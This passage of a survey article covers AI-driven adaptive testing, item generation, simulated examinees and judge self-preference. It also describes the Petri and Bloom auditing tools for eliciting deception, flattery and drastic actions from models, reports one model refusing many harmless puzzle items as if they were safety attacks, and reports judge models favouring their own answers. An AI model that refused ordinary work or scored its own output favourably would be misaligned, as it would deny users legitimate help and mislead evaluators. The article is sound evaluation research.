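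The blind audit is more convincing. Claude read the transcripts without seeing the participants' answers or GPT-5's predictions, and looked for evidence of what each person would choose in each multiple-choice dilemma, 782 cases in all. It found some evidence in 52% of cases, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only nine. Where it found evidence, the option it thought the evidence favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time. Always picking the majority answer would have been right in 48% of the same cases. General statements may be a poor guide to specific choices, since someone who says they value loyalty may still drop a friend who keeps cancelling.

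No human checked either audit, which is a pity, because 46 transcripts aren't many to read.

### What this says about adaptive questions

The transcripts did contain information about personality. When GPT-5 could name two MBTI types for each person, one of them matched the person's own report for 15 participants (33%) with the core questions alone and 25 (54%) with the adaptive follow-ups added. Among the 26 participants who received both kinds of follow-up, there were 11 matches with the core questions alone, 12 with the fixed follow-ups added, and 17 with the adaptive ones added. This is the study's best evidence that adaptive questions can elicit something that fixed ones don't, but it is thin. Participants could report two types if they were unsure, and matches on the Big Five, a more widely accepted set of personality traits, hardly improved (0.604 to 0.617).

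One explanation is that the interviewer tailored its questions to the person but not to what was being measured. Its instructions were to understand the participant as completely as possible, and they did not mention dilemmas. Fisher information, by contrast, is used to select each item to make one particular estimate more precise. An interviewer told which kind of decision mattered might ask much more useful questions. Su and colleagues suggest short scenarios that resemble the target decisions and ask what the person did in the past.

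They conclude that such interviews "elicit traits, not decision policies". But perhaps many participants had no stable policy to elicit. Five pairs of dilemmas each posed the same trade-off in two ways, and participants gave matching answers to only 33% of the pairs. This isn't a proper measure of reliability, because the paired questions differ in more than wording. Nobody repeated the dilemmas a week later, so we can't know how accurate a perfect interviewer could have been. If people would often have changed their answers, 0.40 may be a better result than it seems.

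The study also doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from adaptive follow-ups, since the confidence interval includes an advantage of four percentage points. The full interview beat GPT-5's uninformed guesses by 3.7 points in the group of 26 and did 2.9 points worse in the other 20, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants wrote about a quarter less in response to the fixed follow-ups, and they answered them after the dilemmas, which may have influenced what they wrote. Thirty-six of the 46 participants were in their twenties. All 46 took the same kind of interview, with a handful of follow-ups at the end, so the result is weak evidence about an interviewer that adapts from the first question or has several sessions.

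A larger study points the same way. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American homeowners to an adaptive interview led by GPT-5.1 or to fixed questions without follow-ups. The 139 adaptive interviews produced longer, broader and deeper answers than the 154 fixed ones. A model then used each person's interview to predict their reactions to real advertisements and marketing claims. Predictions from the adaptive interviews were no better than those from the fixed ones, although both were better than predictions from demographics alone.

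Deng and colleagues did improve their predictions of people's ratings by adding each person's response to one similar task. That supports the idea that a question close to the target is more useful than a follow-up about something else. It also means that a rich transcript is no substitute for checking the scores. But if the aim is to discover what customers need, richer answers are valuable in themselves, and adaptive interviews uncovered more needs for the same money.

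### Writing questions at a chosen difficulty

AI examinees can all answer a new question within minutes of its creation, and generative evolving testing (GETA), introduced in 2024, relies on this. *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used GETA to measure how well eight language models conformed to human values on social bias, ethics and toxicity. Here, a model's "ability" is its tendency to respond acceptably, and a question is difficult if it easily provokes a bad response.

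They first trained a question writer, based on Llama 3 8B, on existing questions with estimated difficulties. Each round of the test then works as follows:

1. The program sets the target difficulty for an examinee at its current estimated ability.
2. The writer produces 100 new questions aimed at that difficulty.
3. All eight models answer them, and a neural network estimates the actual difficulty and discrimination of each question from the pattern of answers.
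4. The ten questions closest to the target update the examinee's score.
5. Questions that missed the target by a wide margin become training data for the writer.

This gives a new question a difficulty on a common scale, but it requires far more questions than the scores use. With eight examinees and ten rounds, the method generates 8,000 questions and gives each one to all eight models, although an examinee's score depends on only about 150. It is no more efficient than a question bank, but it supplies new questions that can get harder as models improve.

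Jiang and colleagues judged the scores by how well they correlated with public safety leaderboards and with results on two other sets of questions. They also replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the average correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Estimation method | Questions from a fixed pool | Newly written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional (maximum likelihood) | 0.759 | 0.488 |
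| Neural network | 0.859 | 0.875 |

New questions helped only slightly with the neural network and made the results much worse with conventional estimation. Eight examinees are a tiny calibration sample, so the estimated difficulty of a new question depends heavily on what the estimation method has already learned from older ones. The correlations also come from only eight models, all now old.

Changing the method can reverse a conclusion. On social bias, Llama 2 7B ranked last of the eight models on the static questions and first under GETA. Jiang and colleagues defend the new ranking with a closer comparison, which found bias in 40% of the 7B model's responses and 81% of those from the much larger Llama 2 70B. They suspect that the larger model followed instructions too closely and picked one of the options even when both were biased.

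### Petri and Bloom

Other tests of AI behaviour don't estimate difficulty. In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, released Petri, an open-source tool for finding worrying behaviour such as deception or flattery. A researcher writes a short instruction, called a *seed*, that describes a situation to try. An *auditor* model then holds a conversation with the *target*, the model under test. The auditor plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A *judge* model scores the transcript. The first release included results from 111 seeds and 14 models.

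Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seeds to 181. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were the auditors, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged every transcript. Each target therefore had 362 conversations and 1,086 sets of scores.

Bloom measures how often one known behaviour occurs. The researcher describes the behaviour, and a model works out what to look for, invents scenarios, plays them out with the target model and judges the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did all of this for the published benchmarks of 16 models (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*).

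| Test | Asks the questions | Judges | Overlap with the examinees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are also targets; GPT-5.2 is related to an auditor and judge |
| Bloom benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Other Claude models are targets |
| Bloom case study on self-preference | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.1 is also a target |

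In Petri 2.0, GPT-5.1 also judged conversations that it had led as the auditor. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the strongest results, and both come from families with a judge on the panel. They may well have deserved those results, and using judges from three companies is a safeguard, but average scores across the judges can't show whether the models did. The roles overlap most in the Bloom case study, which tested whether four Claude models favour themselves when choosing between options. One of the four wrote the scenarios and marked the answers.

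Some outside evidence supports Bloom's scores. Opus 4.1's marks had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human marks on 40 transcripts, although Gupta and colleagues had refined the judging instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes. In nine of ten cases, Bloom also distinguished ordinary models from versions with a deliberately added quirk. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

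However, the results depend heavily on which model is the examiner. When four models ran the same scenarios as examiners, with Opus 4.1 always as the judge, GPT-5 barely drew out one of the quirks, a tendency to become more and more cheerful. The gap between the altered and ordinary models was about one point on the ten-point scale with GPT-5 and about six with the others. A low score can therefore mean that the target behaves well or that the examiner isn't good at provoking the behavior.

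Bloom makes its results comparable by averaging over many conversations, since it produces different ones each time, even from the same starting configuration. Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour and found that the overall rates were mostly stable. Averaging accounts for chance differences between conversations, but not for an auditor that is systematically better at testing some models than others.

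Petri's scores are also mainly useful for comparing models within one version of the test. Anthropic notes that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds give the target an opportunity to misbehave. When the company made the scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some of them missed the subtler opportunities. Someone comparing the old and new scores could easily mistake this drop for better behaviour.

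Anthropic has since handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs to make it independent of any AI developer. Version 3.0 combines Petri with Bloom. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom now generates the seeds and the dimensions for judging, then passes them to Petri's auditor and judge. The new owner makes the tool more neutral, but each user still chooses which model fills each role, and can use one model for all of them.

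### Keeping the results comparable

The simplest precaution is to fix the topics and let the model choose only the wording. In the interview experiment, questions written for different people had an average similarity of 0.61 when they were on the same topic and 0.34 when they were on different topics, so the interviewer mostly kept to its plan. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer measures for checking this during development, including the share of planned subtopics that a participant's answers cover, how well the interviewer adapts, and how many leading questions it asks. They tried five AI interviewers on 450 people and on simulated participants, and the two sets of results had an average correlation of 0.86, so a tester could reject a bad interviewer before recruiting anyone. However, two interviews with good coverage can still differ in difficulty.

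To rank examinees, a tester needs a common core of questions that everyone gets in exactly the same words. The tester can calibrate these questions, score them separately and rank by that score alone, using the adaptive questions to explain the result. The ten core questions in the interview experiment wouldn't qualify, because their wording varied. With AI examinees, the tester can also give the best of the newly written questions to every model and add them to the core. Bloom has an option that gives each target identical prompts, but only for tests with a single question and answer.

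The tester should also log the full transcript, the exact models and instructions, and any conclusions the examiner generated before writing each question. The interviewer built by Adeseye and colleagues keeps a record that links each answer to the estimate of the person's expertise, the next question and the check that the question isn't a repeat. Other people can use such a log to mark the answers again or judge whether one examinee had an easier test. The log may also be all that is left of the instrument if the model is withdrawn. In the dilemma study, the model used to interview the first 20 people was no longer available for the other 26.

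The same examinees should also answer a set of fixed questions, about as many and as long as the adaptive ones. Half should get the fixed questions first, and everyone should answer both sets before doing the task the scores are meant to predict. If the adaptive questions don't predict performance on that task better than the fixed ones, the tester should use the fixed ones, which are easier to check and already the same for everybody.

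## Setting the difficulty of items with a model

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Take Out Your Calculators* that a pilot study to estimate the difficulty of new school-test items can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A pilot also can't calibrate an item that nobody solves. A language model can help reduce the cost and time by simulating the examinees. For items that nobody solves, it can supply a difficulty scale that doesn't depend on anyone having answered them.

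### Simulated pupils

Acquaye and colleagues used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an American survey that publishes the percentage of pupils who got each question right. They had open-weight models answer as pupils at four levels, from "below basic" to "advanced", in roughly the national proportions. The share of simulated pupils who got a question right correlated with the real share at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Asking a model directly for the percentage worked poorly, which is some evidence that the models had not simply memorised the published figures.

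The Gemma models, which were weaker at mathematics, made the best predictions. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that a model that solves a problem easily has trouble reproducing a struggling pupil's mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B answered similar shares of the questions correctly (81% and 83%), yet their correlations with real pupils in grade 8 were 0.44 and 0.72.

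Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, gave the simulated pupils more specific weaknesses. Their test has 15 fraction problems that draw on five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number, and 536 real pupils had already taken it. Each simulated pupil's prompt listed which of the five skills the pupil had and which they lacked. The table compares the item difficulties from simulated and real pupils for Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning on, the best of eight model configurations.

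| Simulated pupils | Rank correlation with real difficulty | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| No skill profile | 0.24 | 6.31 |
| Each skill present or absent at random | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Skill profiles as common as among the real pupils | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Without profiles, the simulated pupils were too good and too alike. If nearly all of them get an item right, IRT can't estimate how easy it is. Someone with a new test can't use the approach in the last row, because Zhou and colleagues estimated how common each profile was from the 536 pupils' answers to the same 15 problems.

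The middle row is the fairer result. It is good for ordering items from easy to hard, but less good for an adaptive test, which chooses items by their difficulty relative to the examinee's ability. With a discrimination of 1, an error of 1.30 means that an item chosen to give a pupil a 50% chance of answering correctly may give a 21% or 79% chance instead. If every item were off by the same amount, all pupils' scores would shift equally and their ranking would stay the same, but a fixed pass mark would be wrong.

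Some of the improvement may also come from the profiles. If half the simulated pupils have each skill, and pupils need every skill a problem involves to solve it, about half should solve a problem that needs one skill and about an eighth should solve one that needs three. A teacher could rank the problems in a similar order by counting the skills each one needs, so that count would be a useful baseline.

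### Virtual respondents for questionnaires

In *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, Lim, Song and colleagues (2025) used simulated respondents to choose questionnaire items. They tested validity rather than difficulty, but they checked the simulation against real people more directly than usual.

Lim and colleagues started from the observation that people with the same trait can answer an item differently. For example, an extravert who already has plenty of friends may not care for social events. They call such circumstances *mediators*, and had GPT-4.1 invent them for each trait. GPT-4.1-mini then played 500 respondents, each with a short biography, a mediator and a statement that they valued the trait highly. They kept the items whose answers best tracked the same respondents' answers to an established questionnaire.

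About 77 real people per survey then answered all the candidate items. The table gives the average correlation between their scores on the selected items and their scores on the established scale.

| How the items were chosen | Big Five traits | Schwartz values | VIA character strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.546 | 0.258 | 0.492 |
| A model rated each item directly | 0.599 | 0.332 | 0.561 |
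| Simulation without mediators | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.502 |
| Simulation, mediators invented freely | 0.632 | 0.313 | 0.586 |
| Simulation, mediators from five set categories | 0.587 | 0.347 | 0.557 |
| Simulation, real people's demographics | 0.516 | 0.304 | 0.528 |
| Best possible choice | 0.690 | 0.432 | 0.658 |

Lim and colleagues report that the simulation picked sets in the top 1% of all possible sets for the Big Five and the top 13% for the other two surveys. Those figures use the kind of mediator that worked best for each survey, and a tester would only know which kind that was after surveying real people. Freely invented mediators were best for two surveys, but on Schwartz values they did worse than asking a model to rate the items. Real demographics, such as age, country and occupation, did worse than random selection on the Big Five.

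### When the simulation only describes the model

Simulated respondents can't add information about people beyond what the model has learned and what the prompt provides. Using 5,000 of them instead of 500 gives a tester a more precise estimate of the model's predictions about people. If the model underestimates how hard pupils find long division, adding respondents won't correct the error.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes role-played ability levels as sensitive to both model and prompt, which is a warning sign, and notes that they don't always match the intended students. Some researchers therefore use many different models as the examinees, because their abilities really do differ, though not necessarily in the way people's do.

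The effect can be large. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, screened AI-written personality questionnaire items without any respondents, using embeddings to judge which items belonged together. Changing the embedding model left a median of only 6 of 40 selected items in common. Every completed selection still covered all the intended topics, so a researcher who looked at only one would have had no reason to suspect that the choice of items depended so heavily on the model.

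The tester can check the simulated difficulties against measured ones by giving a random sample of the new items to real examinees. If the simulated difficulties are only shifted or squeezed together, the tester can use the sample to correct them for the remaining items. If they are in the wrong order, the tester still needs the full pilot study.

### Difficulty in bits

Real examinees can't be used to set the difficulty of a question that none of them can answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gets around this by asking examinees to continue sequences, because producing a sequence from a rule is much easier than inferring the rule from the sequence. Its test, C-test ONE, generates each sequence from a rule, so the answer is known even if no examinee can find it.

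The measure of difficulty comes from the theory of computation. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a version that also counts the program's running time. Hernández-Orallo's original C-test, from 1998, used a minimal programming language, in which a program would have to spell out even the days of the week. In the new test, a language model replaces the computer and a hint in ordinary English replaces the program, so "days of the week" is a very short program.

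This *reference model* is a fixed version of a small open-weight model that always picks its most probable next token, so other researchers can recompute the difficulties later. It reads the visible part of the sequence and a hint, and tries to continue. The difficulty is

cost of the cheapest hint that works + log₂(tokens the model used)

Both parts are in bits. The less likely the reference model was to write the hint's words after seeing the sequence, the more bits the hint adds. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 adds 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds about 10. If the model can continue the sequence with no hint, this part is zero.

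The logarithm comes from calculating the work needed to try every possible hint, beginning with the most likely. A 30-bit hint could take about 2³⁰ attempts, or a billion. The total work is the number of attempts multiplied by the tokens per attempt, and on a logarithmic scale this product becomes a sum. Ten more bits mean about a thousand times more work. Examinees presumably don't search this way, so whether the bits predict their success has to be tested.

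### One sequence through three filters

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the items. For one item, it made a rule that cycles through Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week, giving "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and so on.

The first filter is *validity*, which here means only that the rule reliably gives the same sequence. Gemini ran the rule in separate contexts and got the same 70 terms each time.

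The second is *unquestionability*, which means that the intended rule has to be clearly simpler than its rivals, since any finite sequence has many possible continuations. Measured in bits under Qwen3-14B, the main reference model, the shortest wording of the rule was 131.5 bits long. A rival that fits the visible terms but continues differently has to be at least 20.6 bits longer, which is the length of the shortest way to add an exception to a rule. The item failed with five terms visible, because the rival "repeat these five terms" was only 138.9 bits long. It passed with 13 terms visible, when the shortest rival was 165.0 bits long.

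The third is *certification*, in which Qwen3-14B had to produce the next 20 terms with the help of some hint.

| Hint | Cost in bits | Tokens used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,820 | Failed |
| "basic tastes" | 30.8 | 3,723 | Failed |
| "5 basic tastes" | 31.6 | 1,184 | All 20 terms correct |
| "The 5 basic tastes" | 39.5 | 3,136 | All 20 terms correct |

The 13 visible terms include only four tastes: sweet, sour, salty and bitter. Without the number, Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" and missed umami. The winning hint accounts for 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens add 10.2, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits.

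Each examinee then saw the same 13 terms and had three attempts at giving the next five. An attempt succeeded only if all five terms were right, and 14 of the 36 attempts did. The most common wrong answer was to return to "sweet", as the reference model had done.

That answer seems quite reasonable. Gemini wrote a rival with four tastes, but its wording took many bits to encode. Adding the word "four" to the version of the rule that takes the fewest bits would probably add much less than 20.6 bits, and the item would then fail the second filter. Hernández-Orallo checked the items afterwards and found three others certified by Qwen3-14B that had a simpler reading. One used the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers but showed only the first five, which are all below ten. Removing those three strengthened the correlation between difficulty and success from −0.79 to −0.84. Hernández-Orallo suggests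 treating the reference model's unaided answer as a rival in future, which would have caught the taste problem too.

### How well the bits predict success

Gemini generated 151 items, of which 107 were valid. Qwen3-14B found 71 of these unquestionable and certified 51. Twelve language models, from the small OLMo 2 7B to GPT-5.6 Sol, took the test. The rank correlation between an item's difficulty and the models' average success on it was −0.79 (95% confidence interval −0.87 to −0.67).

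| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

This result is impressive because a model with 14 billion parameters set the difficulties without using any examinee's answers. An IRT bank calibrated on a population of models couldn't have ranked the five items that all twelve failed on every attempt.

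As in IRT, an examinee's ability is the difficulty at which its chance of success is 50%. These abilities had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The correlation covers only the ten of the twelve examinees that are on the index. Those ten range from weak to very strong, so most sensible tests would rank them in roughly the right order.

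A cruder measure, the number of characters in Gemini's original rule, did surprisingly well, correlating with success at −0.68. But it did much worse on the items certified by the other two reference models. Its correlation was −0.41 on Qwen3-8B's items, where the full measure gave −0.53, and −0.36 on Phi-4-reasoning's, where the full measure gave −0.72. It also works only on items that have already been through the filters. The token count adds little to the full measure, since the hint cost alone gives −0.78.

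The top of the scale is the most interesting part, but it has the least evidence. Hernández-Orallo calls the range where an examinee should succeed less than a third of the time its "supra-intelligence window". For GPT-5.6 Sol, this window runs from 190 to 380 bits and contains ten items. The model solved two of them on most attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

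What these items measure is also debatable. In one that nobody solved, each term names a snooker ball and a number. To get the number, one multiplies the term's position by the ball's value, squares the result, adds up the digits, adds the position, reverses the digits and halves the answer if it is even. Recovering this rule from 60 examples is hard, but failing to do so may be weak evidence that a system can't find the patterns scientists care about.

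Claude Fable 5.1 refused many of the items, perhaps because they looked like attempts to get around its safety rules, so Hernández-Orallo used a version that passes refused questions to another model. That other model supplied about two fifths of the replies scored as Fable's.

### What depends on the reference model

Two other reference models, Qwen3-8B from the same family and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, priced the same 107 valid items.

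| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquestionable items | 71 | 76 | 80 |
| Certified items | 51 | 32 | 38 |
| Hardest certified item, in bits | 380 | 190 | 187 |
| Correlation of difficulty with success | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.72 |

Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning both certified 28 of the items. The median difficulty of these was 13 bits under Qwen3-14B and 24 bits under Phi-4-reasoning, and the gap was far larger for some individual items. The sequence "o-1, o-2, o-3" had a difficulty of 66 bits under Qwen3-14B, which needed a hint about military pay grades, and 8 bits under Phi-4-reasoning, which needed no hint. A running total based on Islamic daily prayers was easier under Qwen3-14B, at 12 bits, than under Phi-4-reasoning, at 103 bits.

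Hernández-Orallo replies that such a measure is always relative to some machine, and that the choice of machine barely affects the ranking of examinees. The three rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.99. Errors on single items largely average out when everyone answers the whole set, but they would matter more in a short adaptive test.

Another argument is that the bits form a *ratio scale*, like length, with a true zero. Changing the reference model should then change only the unit, like converting metres to feet. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, and straight lines fitted between pairs of reference models passed within 7 bits of zero. This is encouraging, but two very weak examinees had abilities near zero under all three reference models, which helped keep the lines close to zero. Without these examinees, the results are still compatible with lines through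 zero, but the estimates are much less certain. Hernández-Orallo describes this as an empirical check on a possibility, which seems right.

The reference model also affects which items are in the test, because it certifies only items it can solve when given the right hint. Hernández-Orallo therefore kept all three reference models out of the group of examinees. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning answered the 28 shared items without hints, to test whether the difficulties each model had set predicted its own answers better than the other model's did. Qwen3-14B solved 21 items and Phi-4-reasoning solved 15. Each model's own difficulties predicted its answers better, with a correlation stronger by 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and by 0.07 for Phi-4-reasoning. For the other twelve models, the two sets of difficulties predicted answers almost equally well (correlations of −0.35 and −0.33).

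The direction makes sense because the difficulties a model sets reflect its own gaps in knowledge. The size is very uncertain because the 28 items are mostly easy, the two models had different token limits, and the 0.07 nearly disappears if one item is left out. Still, the experiment supports keeping a reference model out of any ranking that uses its own scale.

Those gaps can also make an item look too hard for everyone. Two of the ten items above 190 bits were rated that high because their hints spelled out lists, such as the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest examinees solved one on 78% of attempts and the other on 61%. A longer search for hints that take fewer bits had already lowered both difficulties, and might lower them further.

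The opposite error is possible in principle, because a rule based on a cryptographic code can be short to state but practically impossible to guess from its output. Such items don't get into C-test ONE because the reference model can't compute the code without tools, but they might if it had a calculator or a programming tool.

One way to reduce the dependence is to take the lowest difficulty that any of several reference models gives an item. Across the 62 items that at least one of the three models certified, this difficulty also correlated with success at −0.79. The method doesn't yet help with the ten hardest items, because only Qwen3-14B certified them.

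### Gemini's other jobs

Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the items, checked that the rules worked, marked the answers and took the test. Hernández-Orallo kept it as an examinee partly to see whether its other roles gave it an advantage.

The model showed no obvious favouritism as a judge, though fixed answers leave little room for favouritism. Hernández-Orallo compared its marks with an exact match against the intended answers and found that it had wrongly accepted one of its own answers and between zero and three from each of the other examinees.

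Any advantage Gemini 3.6 Flash had from writing the items would be harder to detect. Its ability was 12 bits higher than its position on the Epoch index would predict, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no part in making the test, was 11 bits higher than predicted. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also had no part, was 9 bits higher and did slightly better than Gemini 3.6 Flash overall. It is a less useful comparison because it comes from the same family and may tend toward the same kinds of rule.

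Having the same model write and check the rules caused at least one error. In an item certified only by Phi-4-reasoning, 15 terms contain the same arithmetic mistake, and Gemini accepted them. An examinee that did the arithmetic correctly could be marked wrong. An ordinary program could have checked the arithmetic. Testing whether Gemini benefits from its own style of rule would require another company's model to write a second set of items for the same twelve examinees.

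## Measuring whether a model favours its own answers

A model that ranks its own answers first may simply have written the best ones, so its rankings need to be compared with those of other judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight language models answer medical questions and then rank one another's answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges usually put them first too. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the others, which was still slightly higher than the rest of the panel placed them.

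To measure self-preference, a researcher has to compare the mark a model gives its own answer with the mark the answer deserves. Nobody knows what mark an answer to an open-ended question deserves, so each method below uses a substitute.

### What other judges make of the same answer

Ansari and colleagues had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked on a medical platform. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. The answers appeared in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them.

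The study's main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven judges minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so the answer's quality cancels out. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average and the others ranked them at about 4.7, a bias of roughly three places. The average bias across all eight judges was 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

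| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Rivals ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
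| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Answer Score Bias makes the same comparison using scores out of 5, and its results often differ from those based on ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above nearly all their rivals, presumably because it scores every model strictly. Ranks avoid this problem because even a strict judge has to rank some answer first.

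But ranks can make an inaccurate judge look biased. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answer at 4.5 on average. If the other judges put that answer at 7, the random judge would show a bias of 2.5 places without favouring its own answer. The small positive figures for the two Qwen models could therefore reflect inaccurate ranking. For a model with strong answers, random errors push the figure down, so the results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra are more convincing. Claude Opus 5 also showed almost as much bias as it could, because the other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0, which limits its figure to about 1.0.

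Answer Rank Bias also counts genuine differences of taste as bias. A judge that gives more weight to sources than the others do will probably write answers with good sources and rank them highly, and that ranking may be correct. Ansari and colleagues are having doctors review the answers without knowing who wrote them, but the review isn't finished. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also uses outside judgements as a stand-in for the quality of open answers, so it too depends on those judgements being right.

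### Tasks with checkable answers

When a program can check the answers, researchers don't need a panel to establish which ones are good. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Chen and colleagues looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right.

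In these cases, most of the self-preference of strong models was legitimate. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time. Its own answers were seldom wrong, but when one was wrong and the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models tended to be better judges overall, but also to favour their own wrong answers more often.

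*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether narrower questions reduce self-preference. Twelve models judged whether an answer met a single yes-or-no criterion, such as whether text contained no commas or code passed a particular test. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues calculated how often it wrongly passed answers that failed a criterion. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

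On simple instructions like the one about commas, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. On programming, GPT-5's ratio was 20. Part of the reason may be that a model that programs well makes subtle mistakes, which any judge would find hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only tests that both programs failed. The ratio was then between 5 and 12, depending on the rival, with wide confidence intervals.

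That is still a lot, but a ratio doesn't show how often a judge wrongly passes answers. A judge that passes 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models' has a ratio of 20, and so does one that passes 60% of its own and 3% of other models'. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, so it can't have passed many failures from other models.

### A statistical model of the scorer and the answer

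Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the measure of quality and a regression to adjust for differences between judges. In simplified form, the regression is

model's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (own answers only) + error

β is how closely the model's scores follow the human ones, and γ is its self-preference. In the paper's example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and leniency is zero. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the model gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other. The full version also has a term for the model's preference for answers from its own model family, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines separately.

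Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers, and three trained people also rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so self-preference could have determined which of them scored higher.

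The regression can only adjust for quality as well as the human ratings measure it. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was low, at 0.28. When the ratings miss real differences in quality, some of a good model's advantage ends up in γ and looks like bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method assumes people and models share other preferences, such as a liking for long answers. Adjusting for length hardly changed the results.

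### The Evaluator Quality Baseline

A model that got a mathematics problem wrong is probably a poor judge of answers to that problem. If it prefers its own wrong answer to a right one, it may be favouring itself, or it may not know which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues proposed a control for this, the Evaluator Quality Baseline, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026).

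The researcher first finds questions that the judge got wrong and a rival got right, and records how often the judge prefers its own answer to the rival's. The researcher then replaces the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and asks the judge to choose again. The question and the right answer stay the same, but neither answer is now the judge's own.

Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time, and the third model's equally wrong answer 35% of the time. Its self-preference is the difference, 5 percentage points. The other 35 points are ordinary bad judgement rather than favouritism, though they are still a good reason not to use this judge.

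Whether a 5-point difference could be due to chance depends on the number of questions. Roytburg and colleagues divide the average of the per-question differences by its standard error. If the differences have a standard deviation of 40 points, 100 questions give a standard error of 4 and a test statistic of 1.25, below the 1.65 or so needed for significance in a one-sided test. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2 and the statistic is 2.5.

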